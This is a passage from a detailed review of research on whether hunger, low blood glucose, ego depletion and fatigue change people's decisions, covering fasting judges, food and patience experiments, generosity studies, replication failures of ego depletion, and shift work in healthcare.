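Muslim judges in Pakistan and India acquit more defendants during Ramadan, the month when observant Muslims eat and drink nothing from dawn to sunset. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, analysed roughly half a million criminal cases that about 10,000 judges decided over half a century. According to *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), a news report on the study, Muslim judges gave about 40% more acquittals during Ramadan, while non-Muslim judges showed no such rise. This result conflicts with the idea that hunger makes judges harsh, which people often conclude from the Israeli parole study.

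The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so Muslim judges did not systematically get weaker prosecutions. The researchers could also compare long fasts with short ones, because the Islamic year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, which moves Ramadan through the seasons, and northern courts have longer summer days than southern ones. AMSE, the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, reports in a summary that each additional hour of fasting made Muslim judges 10% more likely to acquit. A judge who would have acquitted 20 defendants in 100 would acquit 22 after one more hour of fasting.

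The extra acquittals do not seem to have been careless. Mehmood and colleagues found that higher courts reversed fewer of these rulings and that reoffending did not rise.

Hunger is only one possible cause of the leniency. The comparison with non-Muslim judges makes the season and the heat unlikely causes, since those affect everyone in court. But a fasting judge is also thirsty, has probably got up before dawn to eat, and may be missing his coffee or cigarettes. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and charity. Mehmood suggests that the leniency may come from the idea of clemency in the ritual, which he compares to the spirit of Christmas among Christians. He and his colleagues also speculate that fasting improves judges' mood and thinking. Comparing longer and shorter fasts can't separate these explanations, because a longer fast makes a judge hungrier and thirstier and is also a more demanding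 act of worship. If hunger does make judges harsher, something else about Ramadan outweighed that effect.

### Food, vouchers and charity in Hamburg

To isolate the effect of hunger, researchers need people to go without food for non-religious reasons. In the Hamburg experiment, March and colleagues gave 70 fasting volunteers a protein shake on only one of their two visits. The choices had real consequences because, at the end of each visit, the researchers gave volunteers the food they had picked in one of the food choices and carried out one choice from either the voucher task or the charity task.

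March and colleagues expected hungry people to choose tastier food, sooner vouchers and more money for themselves. They had preregistered a different prediction about charity, that hunger would make selfish people more selfish and generous people more generous, but the data did not support that either. The table gives the odds of each choice when hungry divided by the odds when fed, adjusted for where people looked. The intervals are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

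| Choice | Odds ratio, hungry against fed | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastier food over healthier food | 1.22 | 1.00 to 1.48 | 0.049 |
| Smaller voucher soon over larger one later | 1.21 | 0.91 to 1.60 | 0.192 |
| More for oneself over more for the charity | 0.84 | 0.60 to 1.18 | 0.309 |

March and colleagues conclude that hunger changes decisions about food but not other decisions. Turhan (2026) says this more bluntly in *New publication in Scientific Reports*, an announcement from the Hamburg psychology department: "Hunger does not make us more impatient or more selfish."

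The results for patience don't justify a firm claim that hunger affects only food choices. On the logarithmic scale of the original analysis, the effect of hunger was 0.198 for food (standard error 0.099) and 0.188 for vouchers (standard error 0.144). The claim would need evidence that these effects differ, but the difference is 0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.34 either way.

The charity estimate, 0.175, is also of similar size but probably has the opposite sign. March and colleagues print all three estimates as positive numbers, but the test statistics beside them are about −2.0 for food, −1.3 for vouchers and +1.0 for charity. In their earlier paper on the food task, March and Gluth report the effect of being fed as −0.211. If the later analysis uses the same coding, as the table assumes, hungry people leaned towards tastier food and sooner vouchers but gave slightly more to charity.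 The interval for the charity estimate is still compatible with hunger making people somewhat more selfish.

The voucher task was also not very sensitive. A typical volunteer took the sooner voucher about one time in eight, presumably because most of the larger vouchers were plainly worth the wait. At that rate, an odds ratio of 1.2 means a change in only about two choices in a hundred.

March and colleagues have other evidence for their conclusion. Hungry volunteers spent more time looking at the pictures of food and less at the health grades beside them (d = 0.31), but hunger did not clearly change where they looked in the other two tasks. The contrast between food and non-food choices was also sharper when the researchers used the change in each person's hunger rating to predict choices. The researchers say they might have missed a wider effect because book vouchers and donations may have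 been too unexciting, and because a protein shake may satisfy the appetite for food without having the other effects of carbohydrates. They cite an experiment in which people punished unfair behaviour more after a meal with a high ratio of carbohydrate to protein.

A p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence even for the food effect, and the 2025 paper adds no independent result because it analyses the same choices by the same 70 people. It does show that the finding is less fragile than the p-value suggests, because the effect was markedly stronger when March and Gluth looked at whether people chose the food with more calories, or whether they chose the food they had said they wanted more. One of the paper's reviewers thought that hungry people might simply prefer calories, and that calling their choices unhealthy was misleading. March and Gluth agree in their published reply that the data fit this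 interpretation.

### What hunger does to the weighing

March and Gluth studied how hunger changed food choices using the diffusion decision model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. As someone compares two foods, the total drifts towards one of them, and she chooses when it reaches the boundary for either food. The drift is faster when one option is much better, so easy choices are quick and consistent. When the options are close in value, the noise matters more, so the same person may choose differently on different occasions.

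In the basic version, the direction of the drift depends on the difference in value between options i and j:

VD = ω(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) + (1 − ω)(Hᵢ − Hⱼ)

T is the person's rating of how tasty each food is, and H is her rating of how healthy it is, both on a scale from 1 to 10. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the importance of taste, and 1 − ω is the importance of health.

Suppose a chocolate bar is 4 points tastier than a cucumber and 5 points less healthy. If taste and health count equally, ω is 0.5 and the difference is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, so the evidence drifts towards the cucumber. If ω rises to 0.6 and the ratings stay the same, the difference is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, so the evidence drifts towards the chocolate. The drift changes direction when ω is 5/9, or about 0.56.

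Because of the noise, the favoured option doesn't always win. If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries, the chance of choosing the chocolate is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αv))

where α is the distance between the boundaries and v is the drift, which is the value difference multiplied by a constant. With an invented constant of 0.5 and boundaries 2 apart, the chance of choosing chocolate is 38% when ω is 0.5 and 60% when ω is 0.6.

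The real volunteers cared much more about taste than this. The middle of the estimated range for ω was about 0.76 when they were fed and 0.86 when they were hungry, so they would have tended to pick this chocolate bar in either state. Hunger mattered for foods that were slightly tastier but much less healthy. For example, a snack that is 1 point tastier and 5 points less healthy has a value difference of −0.44 at a weight of 0.76 and +0.16 at 0.86.

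March and Gluth compared eight versions of the model. The best one also included where people were looking, so that information counts for less while a person looks at something else. Each food picture came with a Nutri-Score, a coloured grade from A to E for nutritional quality. While volunteers looked at the picture instead of the grade, health kept about 80% of its normal weight if they had eaten, but only about 10% if they were hungry, an estimate compatible with zero.

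When someone with ω at 0.5 looks at the picture of the chocolate bar, taste contributes 2 points in its favour. If she is fed, health contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points against it, and the two cancel out. If she is hungry, health contributes only 0.25 points against it, and the evidence drifts quickly towards the chocolate. These figures leave out the model's separate discount for the food she isn't looking at.

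A hungry person has good reason to give taste and calories more weight, since she needs food. It is harder to justify ignoring health whenever the label is out of view, because she still has the same reason to care about it. March and Gluth speculate that hunger makes people less able, or less willing, to keep health in mind while a tempting picture is in front of them. They inferred this from choices, response times and eye movements, and did not measure memory directly.

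Estimates from the same kind of model indicate that hunger may have made people slightly less patient in the voucher task, which did not involve food. In the model, the evidence need not start halfway between the boundaries, and someone who expects to prefer one kind of option starts closer to that option's boundary. If two options are equally attractive, the chance of choosing one is the starting point's distance from the other option's boundary, as a share of the distance between the boundaries. In the voucher task, people started closer to the patient option, but less so when hungry. The estimates imply that they would take the sooner of two equally attractive vouchers about 44% of the time when fed and 46% when hungry. March and colleagues had not predicted this shift, so the finding needs to be replicated.

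### Patience for money and music

Skrynka and Vincent ran a more sensitive test of patience. Their computer program adjusted the offers to each person's earlier answers, to spend little time on choices that were obvious for that person. Fifty people in Dundee took part twice, once after eating within the past two hours and once after fasting for at least ten. They chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, for chocolate bars, money and song downloads. Skrynka and Vincent included songs because songs don't relieve hunger, whereas a hungry person might have good reason to want money sooner, to buy food.

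Hunger made people more impatient for chocolate, money and songs. Skrynka and Vincent express impatience as a half-life, the delay after which a reward is worth half as much to the person. Under hyperbolic discounting, the half-life is 1/k, where k is the person's impatience. The median half-life for chocolate fell from 35 days to 3, so ten bars in a week are worth about eight bars today to someone who has eaten, but only three to someone who is hungry. For money, the half-life fell from 90 days to 40, which reduces the value today of £20 in a month from about £15 to £11.50. For songs, it fell from 40 days to 12.

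Hunger's effect on impatience had a d of 1.30 for food, 0.63 for money and 0.62 for music. The data fitted an increase in impatience better than no effect, by a factor of about 45 for money and about 43 for music. Since hunger affected choices about songs about as much as choices about money, money's use for buying food can't fully explain why hunger changed choices that didn't involve food.

These figures may well be too high. The rewards were hypothetical, and the participants knew which session was the hungry one. They also answered near-identical questions about chocolate, money and music in the same session, so an impatient way of answering may have carried over from one to the next. All the fasted sessions took place in the morning, and the others may not have. The effect size also depends on how it is calculated. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review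 of such experiments, puts this study's effect on money at 0.84.

The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions. Treating the Hamburg voucher result as an ordinary comparison of each person with themselves gives a d of about 0.16, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 0.39. The Dundee interval for money is 0.24 to 1.04, so an effect of about 0.3 on patience would be compatible with both.

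At least one experiment found the opposite. In *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, people made 27 hypothetical choices, such as €27 today or €50 in 21 days, and the hungry group was more patient than the group that had eaten. Skrynka and Vincent point out that the hungry group was also more patient about food, which is hard to reconcile with most other research. They suspect the cause is that the experiment compared different people instead of testing the same people twice, so naturally patient people may have ended up in the hungry group by chance.

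Missing a meal probably makes people much more impatient for food and slightly more impatient for other things. This fits the later version of Loewenstein's theory better than the original, which held that people become impatient only for the thing they need.

### Generosity and cooperation

*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) tested whether hunger makes people selfish, as most people expect, in four studies with 795 participants in Germany. In the largest, the researchers approached 363 people outside a university cafeteria, either just before or just after lunch. Those going in rated their hunger at 7.7 out of 10 on average, and those coming out at 1.8.

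Each person divided either €6 or ten packs of nuts with an anonymous stranger, who had to accept whatever they got. Those dividing money gave away an average of €2.60 before lunch and €2.67 after it. The difference was also small for nuts, although one might expect hunger to matter more when dividing food. People gave away 5.2 packs before lunch and 5.4 after it. Hungry people were also about as likely as the others to volunteer for a future study without pay (45% against 47%).

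The researchers did not randomly assign hunger in the cafeteria study, so people who arrived before lunch may differ in other ways from those who left after it. Two of the other studies were laboratory experiments that randomly assigned who was fed. Everyone came in without breakfast, and half then got chocolate pudding in one experiment, or buns, grape juice and glucose in the other. Both experiments included a game in which three players could each put money into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally among the players. Each euro a player put in therefore returned only 50 cents to her, but also gave 50 cents to each of the others.

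In the first experiment, players started with €8, and the hungry ones put in more than the others (€4.52 against €3.74). In the second, players started with €10, and the hungry ones put in slightly less (€5.73 against €6.04). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Häusser and colleagues then combined all their results in two groups. In tasks where only the participant's decision mattered, such as dividing the nuts, hunger reduced generosity (d = 0.11), with an interval that only just excludes zero. In games where the result also depended on other players' choices, hungry participants cooperated slightly more (d = −0.08), but the interval included zero. The researchers suggest that even if hunger makes people more inclined to keep things for themselves, hungry people still consider how others will respond. In the cafeteria, people who had not yet eaten reported less self-control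 but were no less generous.

An effect of 0.11 is small but may not be trivial. If half of people would agree to donate when fed, an effect of this size would mean that about 45% would agree when hungry. Doris would count such an influence as a defeater. But the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and results from the Hamburg charity task were, if anything, in the opposite direction. Sceptics about felt choice would need better evidence before using hunger-induced selfishness as an example.

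People expect hunger to reduce giving much more than it does. In a fifth study, Häusser and colleagues described the money version of the cafeteria task to 197 people, told them the average amount given after lunch, and paid them for accurately guessing the average given before lunch. The average guess was €1.96, which was 71 cents below the after-lunch average and ten times the actual difference of 7 cents. Four in five said that hunger makes people more selfish.

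In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* reports that very hungry people and very full people both rejected unfair offers more often, while mildly hungry people accepted fair and unfair offers at similar rates. If that is right, some experiments could miss an effect of hunger because they compared only very hungry people with very full people, who make similar choices. But dividing people into three groups instead of two gives researchers more chances to find a pattern by accident, so the result needs independent confirmation.

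All these studies concern ordinary hunger in well-fed populations. Häusser and colleagues state that they did not study hunger caused by poverty, war or disaster, and Loewenstein's claim that need makes people selfish was mainly about intense states. However, Häusser and colleagues mention that people in some small-scale societies share more when food is scarce.

### Low glucose, risk and mental performance

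Many researchers have studied blood glucose instead of felt hunger. Orquin and Kurzban (2016), in *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making*, combined 42 such studies and found that the effect varied with the type of decision. Low glucose made people more impatient for food and, to a lesser extent, for money. It also made them rely more on intuition than on deliberation, but only in decisions that had nothing to do with food.

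Orquin and Kurzban conclude, like March and colleagues, that the effects are specific to particular domains. But March and colleagues mean that hunger does not affect choices unrelated to food, whereas Orquin and Kurzban mean that low glucose affects those choices differently from choices about food. Their result on intuition is therefore evidence against the idea that a bodily need for food changes only decisions about food. Even so, Häusser and colleagues take the meta-analysis as a sign that earlier research had overestimated how much glucose matters.

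The difference between food and other rewards is clearest in risk-taking. In *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist (2020) found that low glucose made people more willing to gamble on how much food they would get, but not more willing to eat food that might harm them. Low glucose did not increase risk-taking for other rewards overall, although results varied between studies.

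They explain this with the energy budget rule, from research on how animals look for food. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One bush reliably provides 8, and another provides either 4 or 12 with equal odds. Both average 8, but the bird will die if it chooses the safe bush and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the risky one. If it needed only 6 units, it should choose the safe bush. An animal short of energy therefore has good reason to gamble on how much food it gets. It has no similar reason to eat something poisonous, and a person who has missed lunch has no similar reason to gamble with her savings. In this respect, at least, people seem to respond sensibly to low glucose.

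Hunger could also affect unrelated choices by making people think less clearly. Bamberg and Moreau (2025) combined 71 studies of fasting and mental performance, with 3,484 participants, and found no meaningful average difference between people who had fasted and people who had eaten. When fasting did impair performance, it was mostly in tasks that involved food. March and colleagues cite an experiment in which hungry people were no worse at holding back a response and gathered information in much the same way as fed people. A judge or investor who has skipped a meal can therefore probably follow an argument as well as usual. If she decides differently, it is more likely because she wants or notices different things than because she is generally thinking less well.

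## Whether self-control runs down and glucose restores it

Danziger and colleagues drew on a theory by the social psychologist Roy Baumeister when they suggested that a run of cases drains a parole judge's mental resources. Baumeister proposed that people have a single limited supply of self-control, which they use to resist cake, hide anger and concentrate on dull work. Doing any of these would leave less for the next, a state he called ego depletion. The theory fits the common experience of eating sensibly all day and then finishing a packet of biscuits at night. It also makes the less obvious prediction that resisting food should make people give up sooner on a puzzle.

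### Radishes and chocolate

Baumeister and three colleagues tested that prediction in an experiment published in 1998, which one of them later described for general readers in The Psychologist. Students arrived having skipped a meal and sat down in front of freshly baked cookies, sweets and a bowl of radishes. The researchers told some of them to eat only the radishes and left them alone with the food for five minutes. Others could eat the sweets, and a third group skipped the food stage. Everyone then tried to solve puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who ate sweets and 21 for those who had seen no food.

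The third group makes the result more convincing. People who ate sweets lasted no longer than people who ate nothing, so a lack of sugar probably doesn't explain why the radish eaters gave up sooner. But each group had only about 20 students, and the difference between the radish and sweets groups was a Cohen's d of about 1.8, close to the 1.96 that Lakens found too large to believe in the parole study. Giving up early on an impossible puzzle also may not be a failure of self-control. Someone who has just eaten radishes beside a tray of warm cookies may stop because she feels she has done enough for the experimenter.

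Later researchers kept the two-stage design and changed the tasks. One group starts with a task that needs self-control and the other with an easier version, and then everyone does a second task that needs self-control (Englert and Bertrams, 2021, *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*). A common choice is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, such as "red" printed in blue. In the easy version, the word and the colour match. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* cites a first meta-analysis of 198 such studies, which found an average effect of d = 0.62. At that size, a random person from the easy condition would outperform a random person from the hard one about 67% of the time. The meta-analysis was the best evidence for the theory, because the tasks had little in common except the need for restraint.

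### Sugar as fuel

The original theory did not identify the resource. In *Self-control relies on glucose as a limited energy source* (2007), Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues proposed that it was glucose. They concluded from nine studies that self-control lowers blood glucose, that people with low glucose after a first task do worse on a second, and that a sugary drink removes this impairment.

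In the first study, students who had not eaten for three hours watched a film while words appeared at the bottom of the screen. Glucose fell in those who had to avoid looking at the words. In the drink experiments, people used self-control, drank lemonade containing either sugar or a sugar-free sweetener, and did a second task 15 minutes later. The wait was meant to let the glucose reach the brain (Sanders, 2012).

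The psychologist Robert Kurzban (2010), in *Does the Brain Consume Additional Glucose During Self-Control Tasks?*, objected that such short tasks use almost no extra energy. The whole brain burns about a quarter of a calorie per minute, or 1.25 calories in five minutes. Brain-imaging research suggests that a task may raise local energy use by as little as 1%. A 1% increase across the whole brain for five minutes would use an extra 0.0125 calories. Even a 10% increase would use less than 0.2 calories, a tenth of the calories in a Tic Tac. By comparison, a packet of the sweetener in the placebo lemonade contains 3 calories.

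Vigorous exercise uses far more glucose than a self-control task does, so on this theory it should badly impair self-control. Kurzban cites experiments in which exercise improved performance on the Stroop task and similar tests.

Kurzban also asked Gailliot for the original data. Gailliot replied that the file for the first study was corrupted, but supplied data from four other studies that had measured glucose before and after a first task. The published paper had not reported whether glucose fell in these studies, and Kurzban found no reliable fall in any of them. The participants had not fasted, so glucose from recent meals could have hidden a small drop. But most depletion experiments do not ask people to fast, so a theory that holds only for fasting people cannot explain their results.

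Some evidence does suggest that exerting self-control lowers blood glucose. In an experiment by Dvorak and Simons, 180 people who had fasted for three hours watched a funny video and a disgusting one. Glucose fell from 97 to 92 milligrams per decilitre in those who had to suppress their emotions, and from 98 to 95 in those who did not. Kurzban accepts the result but suggests that the rest of the body, rather than the brain, may have used the extra glucose.

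*Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* (2018) argues that glucose can limit thinking and that critics have made errors about physiology. But its subtitle calls self-control "neither exception nor exceptional", and this concession is a problem for Baumeister. If all mental work uses the same fuel, so do the easy tasks in these experiments, and resisting a temptation need not use more of it than reading a map.

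### Sugar that nobody swallows

Sugar can restore self-control as fuel only if it reaches the brain. University of Georgia's *Sugar boosts self-control, UGA study says* describes an experiment in which sugar could not have reached the brain in time. The 51 students first crossed out the letter e throughout a page of a statistics book, then did the Stroop task while rinsing their mouths with lemonade. Students whose lemonade contained sugar did better than those given a sugar substitute.

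Molden and colleagues reported a similar result from four experiments, in an abstract quoted in *Carbs and self control* (Bownds, 2012). Rinsing the mouth with carbohydrate improved self-control immediately without raising blood glucose, and precise measurements showed that people used no extra carbohydrate while exerting self-control. In the five studies of *The sweet taste of success*, a glucose rinse helped people who had already done a demanding task but made no difference to those who had not.

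Sugar in the mouth may instead act as a signal. According to *Effects of Carbohydrate Mouth Rinse on Human Capacity and Performance*, a 2026 review of 90 trials, receptors in the mouth detect carbohydrate, whether or not it tastes sweet, and activate brain regions involved in reward and motivation. This would explain why the sweetener did not work as well. Kurzban describes similar findings in cyclists, who performed better when they rinsed their mouths with glucose but not when researchers infused it into their blood.

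The rinsing experiments also have a weakness, because researchers were trying to explain how sugar cures depletion before anyone had established that depletion occurs. Still, the results are a problem for the fuel theory. If they are right, people do not need the fuel, and if not, the results of the very similar experiments with sugary drinks may be wrong too.

### Correcting the average and repeating the experiment

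The average effect of 0.62 came from published studies, so publication bias may have inflated it. This bias inflates the results of small studies most, because they need larger effects to reach significance. Statisticians can therefore fit a line through the results from small to large studies and extend it to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studies with a standard error of 0.4 have an average effect of 0.8, and studies with a standard error of 0.2 have an average effect of 0.4. The estimated effect at a standard error of zero would then be zero.

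Evan Carter and colleagues corrected the depletion literature for this kind of bias and found an effect close to zero. The correction is not decisive, because small studies could also show larger effects if they used more demanding tasks. New experiments whose plans are fixed in advance avoid this problem.

Martin Hagger, who had led the meta-analysis that estimated the ego-depletion effect at 0.62, organised the first large replication. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. It found an effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

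Kathleen Vohs, who has long worked with Baumeister, led a second test, published in 2021, in which 36 laboratories each used one of two procedures, with 3,531 people in total. The effect size was 0.06, and the data were about four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under a hypothesis of an effect of around 0.3. Englert and Bertrams maintain that this test, like earlier ones, is evidence neither for nor against depletion.

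Dang and colleagues obtained the most favourable result of the three in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), which covers 12 laboratories and 1,775 people. They chose two tasks that had recently produced a medium-sized effect in a preregistered experiment. People did the Stroop task and then had to look away from a flash on a screen. The effect was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 when participants who might have been responding at random were excluded.

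The average effect across the three projects, weighted by the number of people, is about 0.06 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a rested person would outperform a depleted one about 52% of the time. A laboratory would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect of 0.10. The hundreds of small experiments that reported success could not have found the effect reliably unless it was much larger or results were reported very selectively.

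Smaller projects had similar results. Xu, Demos and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control*, ran four studies, two of them with adults from the community, and measured self-control before and after the first task. They found no sign of depletion in how long people squeezed a handgrip or how well they did on the Stroop task. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also found none in data from Many Labs 3, a project that repeated psychology experiments at many sites.

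### What defenders of the theory reply

Baumeister and Vohs objected that the 2016 project had used a poor task. In the usual version, people cross out every e on a page until this becomes a habit, then follow a new rule that requires them to break it. The 2016 version ran on a computer and left out the first stage, so participants had little habit to resist. A columnist concedes in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* that researchers had used this version less than others, but doubts that Baumeister and Vohs would have complained if the result had been positive. The objection applies less to the 2021 project, which Vohs led. In an unplanned analysis of that project, the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue, as one would expect if the tasks had depleted only some participants.

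The other main reply is that laboratory tasks are too short and mild. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, distinguish mild depletion from severe. Their updated theory relies more on conservation, in which a mildly depleted person holds back her remaining self-control in case she needs it later.

In *The long reach of self-control*, Baumeister, Vonasch and Sjåstad (2020) write that people act "as if the exertions consumed a limited energy resource". They link depletion to physical energy and say that depleted people become more passive, choose more superficially and avoid choices. In a 2024 review, *Self-control and limited willpower*, Baumeister and three co-authors say that the depletion effect now replicates well, and they recommend longer and stronger manipulations.

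Longer tasks are worth trying, but they can't restore confidence in the earlier evidence. The radish eaters resisted temptation for five minutes, and many later experiments used tasks about as short. If five minutes is too little to deplete anyone, something else must have produced the large effects those experiments reported.

### Effort as a cost

Perhaps tired people can still control themselves but need a better reason to. On this view, concentrating takes effort, and a person keeps going as long as the reward, minus that effort, is worth more to her than the best alternative, whose value is called the opportunity cost. Kurzban and others have argued that tiredness is a feeling that signals this comparison is shifting in favor of doing something else.

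Suppose a student values revising for an exam at 6 and watching a film at 3, and the effort of revising subtracts 2. Revising has a net value of 4, so she carries on. By evening the effort subtracts 4, which lowers the net value to 2, and she switches to the film. If the exam is tomorrow and she values revising at 10, its net value is 6 and she continues, although she is just as tired. If her self-control had run out, she could not continue however near the exam was.

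Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, cite evidence that exhausted people perform better when they are paid more. Tiredness also doesn't depend closely on how much control a task needs. *Towards a domain-general mechanistic model of fatigue* describes an experiment with 48 people, 31 of whom had a brain injury. Participants reported about as much fatigue from a trivial letter-recognition task as from a harder memory task. The trivial task can hardly have used much self-control, though its tedium may have made other activities more attractive. Robison (2025), in *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers*, similarly suggests that a challenging goal can prevent mental fatigue.

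*Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* reports that, among people with and without depression, those with more fatigue were less willing to take on mental work, especially the hardest work. There was no evidence that they cared less about the reward. This fits the idea that fatigue makes people more reluctant to exert effort. However, the study did not make anyone tired, so the people who reported more fatigue may have been reluctant for some other reason.

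Kurzban explains the role of glucose in a similar way. He suggests that the brain uses glucose levels to direct attention, just as thirst makes an animal look for water. A person running low on energy may pay less attention to a psychologist's puzzles because finding food has become more important, even though her brain has plenty of fuel to solve them.

Wiehler and colleagues see two problems with a theory based purely on costs and benefits. If there is a good reason to switch to another activity, the brain could switch without making the person feel tired. And in burnout and depression, fatigue prevents people from doing things they might enjoy. The theory also doesn't explain why effort should be costly. Otto (2026) reviews several proposed explanations and notes that neuroscientists have not agreed on one.

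### Glutamate after a day of mental work

Wiehler and colleagues propose a physical reason why self-control gets harder with use. They kept 40 people at mental tasks for more than six hours, with letters appearing on a screen every 1.6 seconds. In one task, people said whether each letter matched an earlier one, which was three places back for 24 of them and one place back for the other 16. In the other task, they sorted letters by a rule that changed 12 times in every 24 letters for the first group and once for the second.

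After each block of 24 letters, participants chose between €50 and a smaller reward that involved little or no waiting, effort or risk. To get the €50, they had to accept a longer wait for a bank transfer, half an hour of mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers had adjusted the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time.

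As the day went on, the group with the hard tasks increasingly chose options that involved less waiting or less of either kind of effort, while the other group did not clearly change. The shift did not appear in choices about risk. BrainFacts' *Glutamate buildup in prefrontal cortex may indicate mental fatigue* (2022) puts the difference at around 10% more impulsive choices.

Yet the hard group's accuracy stayed above 80% and fell no faster than the easy group's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, which six hours of demanding work should have drained. Wiehler and colleagues explain that correct answers remained worth the effort because they earned money, whereas the benefit of thinking carefully about the €50 choices was harder to judge.

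A tired person has an obvious reason to avoid another half-hour of work but not to want a bank transfer sooner, so fatigue is an incidental influence on the choice about the transfer. She would also have had trouble detecting that influence, because the two groups reported similar increases in tiredness but only one group's choices shifted.

The researchers also scanned participants' brains with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures chemicals in living tissue, to measure glutamate. Brain cells use glutamate more than any other chemical to excite one another, but it can be harmful if too much collects outside the cells. The researchers hypothesized that concentrating for hours releases glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in control, and that the brain limits the build-up by making further control more effortful. At the end of the day, glutamate there was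 about 8% higher in the hard group than in the easy one. Both groups had looked at letters all day, and their glutamate levels in the visual cortex did not differ.

However, the difference arose mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, whereas the researchers had predicted a rise in the hard group. They suggest that the unfamiliar scanner had raised everyone's level in the morning. A second measure, of how freely glutamate and the related chemical glutamine move through the tissue, did rise in the hard group. People in whom it rose more also shifted more towards options that required less effort or waiting (r = 0.43, p = 0.039). The correlation between this shift and the amount of glutamate was 0.30 and not significant. These results are tentative because the sample was small, and Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that altered glutamate could show that it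 causes the shift.

Later studies have not settled the matter. Barakat, Brochard and colleagues (2025), in *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, scanned 69 people before they did any tasks. Glutamate, lactate and aspartate in a different frontal region together helped predict how often each person would choose difficult mental work for more money. But the study compared different people, so it doesn't show what happens to one person over a day.

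*Mental fatigue and brain activation* (2026), a review of nine studies with 235 participants, found that fatigue was repeatedly associated with higher activity in prefrontal regions. Wiehler's group earlier found lower activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex when tired people made choices. Both findings could be true if tired people work harder to keep performing a task that matters to them and put less effort into other decisions. Another 2026 review, *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, proposes a different mechanism involving the charged particles around brain cells.

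### Separating a spent resource from a change in willingness

The simplest way to test whether tired people have lost the ability to control themselves is to offer them more money. If they then do as well as rested people on the same pay, they still had the ability. But Baumeister's updated theory also allows for this result, because a mildly depleted person could use self-control she had been saving.

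A stricter test would keep pay high for many hours, until any reserve must be gone. If a resource runs out, tired people will eventually do worse than rested ones, however large the bonus, until they rest or replenish it. If tired people are only less willing to make an effort, a large enough bonus should close the gap. The six-hour Paris experiment comes closest to such a test, and paid performance held up, but the pay did not vary and the two groups did different versions of the tasks.

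A more specific test would be to infuse glucose into the blood of some tired people without telling them, and have others rinse their mouths with it and spit it out. If glucose works as fuel, only the infusion should restore self-control. If it works as a signal of food or reward, only the rinse should help, as was the case for the cyclists.

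## Whether long shifts and lost sleep change decisions

Decision fatigue is the claim that after making many decisions, people make later ones less carefully or fall back on a default. Most ego-depletion experiments tire people for a few minutes and then test them on a puzzle or a handgrip. Nurses and doctors make decisions about real patients for hours, so if making decisions wears people down, the records of hospitals and medical helplines should show it.

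### A Scottish helpline and a Swedish clinic

Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied 150 nurses on Scotland's national medical helpline. They recorded two shifts for each nurse and analysed 3,948 incoming calls. In about 78% of these, the nurse arranged for the caller to see or speak to another health professional within 12 hours. The researchers treat this choice as safe, and also as easy because the nurse doesn't have to explain how to manage the problem at home and someone else takes over responsibility.

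The odds of a cautious decision rose by 5.5% (95% interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each call a nurse had taken since her last break, or by about 20% with each hour. Nurses worked for a little over two hours between breaks on average, and over that time the share of cautious decisions rose from 75.4% to 82.0% (a Cohen's d of about 0.2). Neither the number of calls nor the hours worked since the start of the shift made a clear difference. Allan and colleagues conclude that frequent short breaks would help more than shorter shifts.

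The way the helpline handles busy periods may explain some of this. When demand is high, it puts urgent callers through and queues the others for a nurse to ring back later. Allan and colleagues left out the return calls, because nurses knew in advance that these were unlikely to be urgent, so the remaining calls from busy periods were more urgent than usual. Nurses presumably also go longest without a break during busy periods, because the researchers identified breaks by 15-minute gaps between calls. Cautious decisions could therefore rise with the number of calls since a break even if nobody was tired. The researchers adjusted for the hour of the day, but that removes only regular changes in demand, and they had no information about what callers said.

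The other much-cited study is by Emil Persson and three colleagues, who worked with the Swedish orthopaedic clinic where bookings for surgery halved over a half-day shift. *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, an interview about the study, reports that it covered 848 appointments in 133 shifts, and that the researchers considered it a natural experiment because the clinic's scheduling was not supposed to take account of how serious a patient's problem was. Swedish surgeons also have no financial reason to operate.

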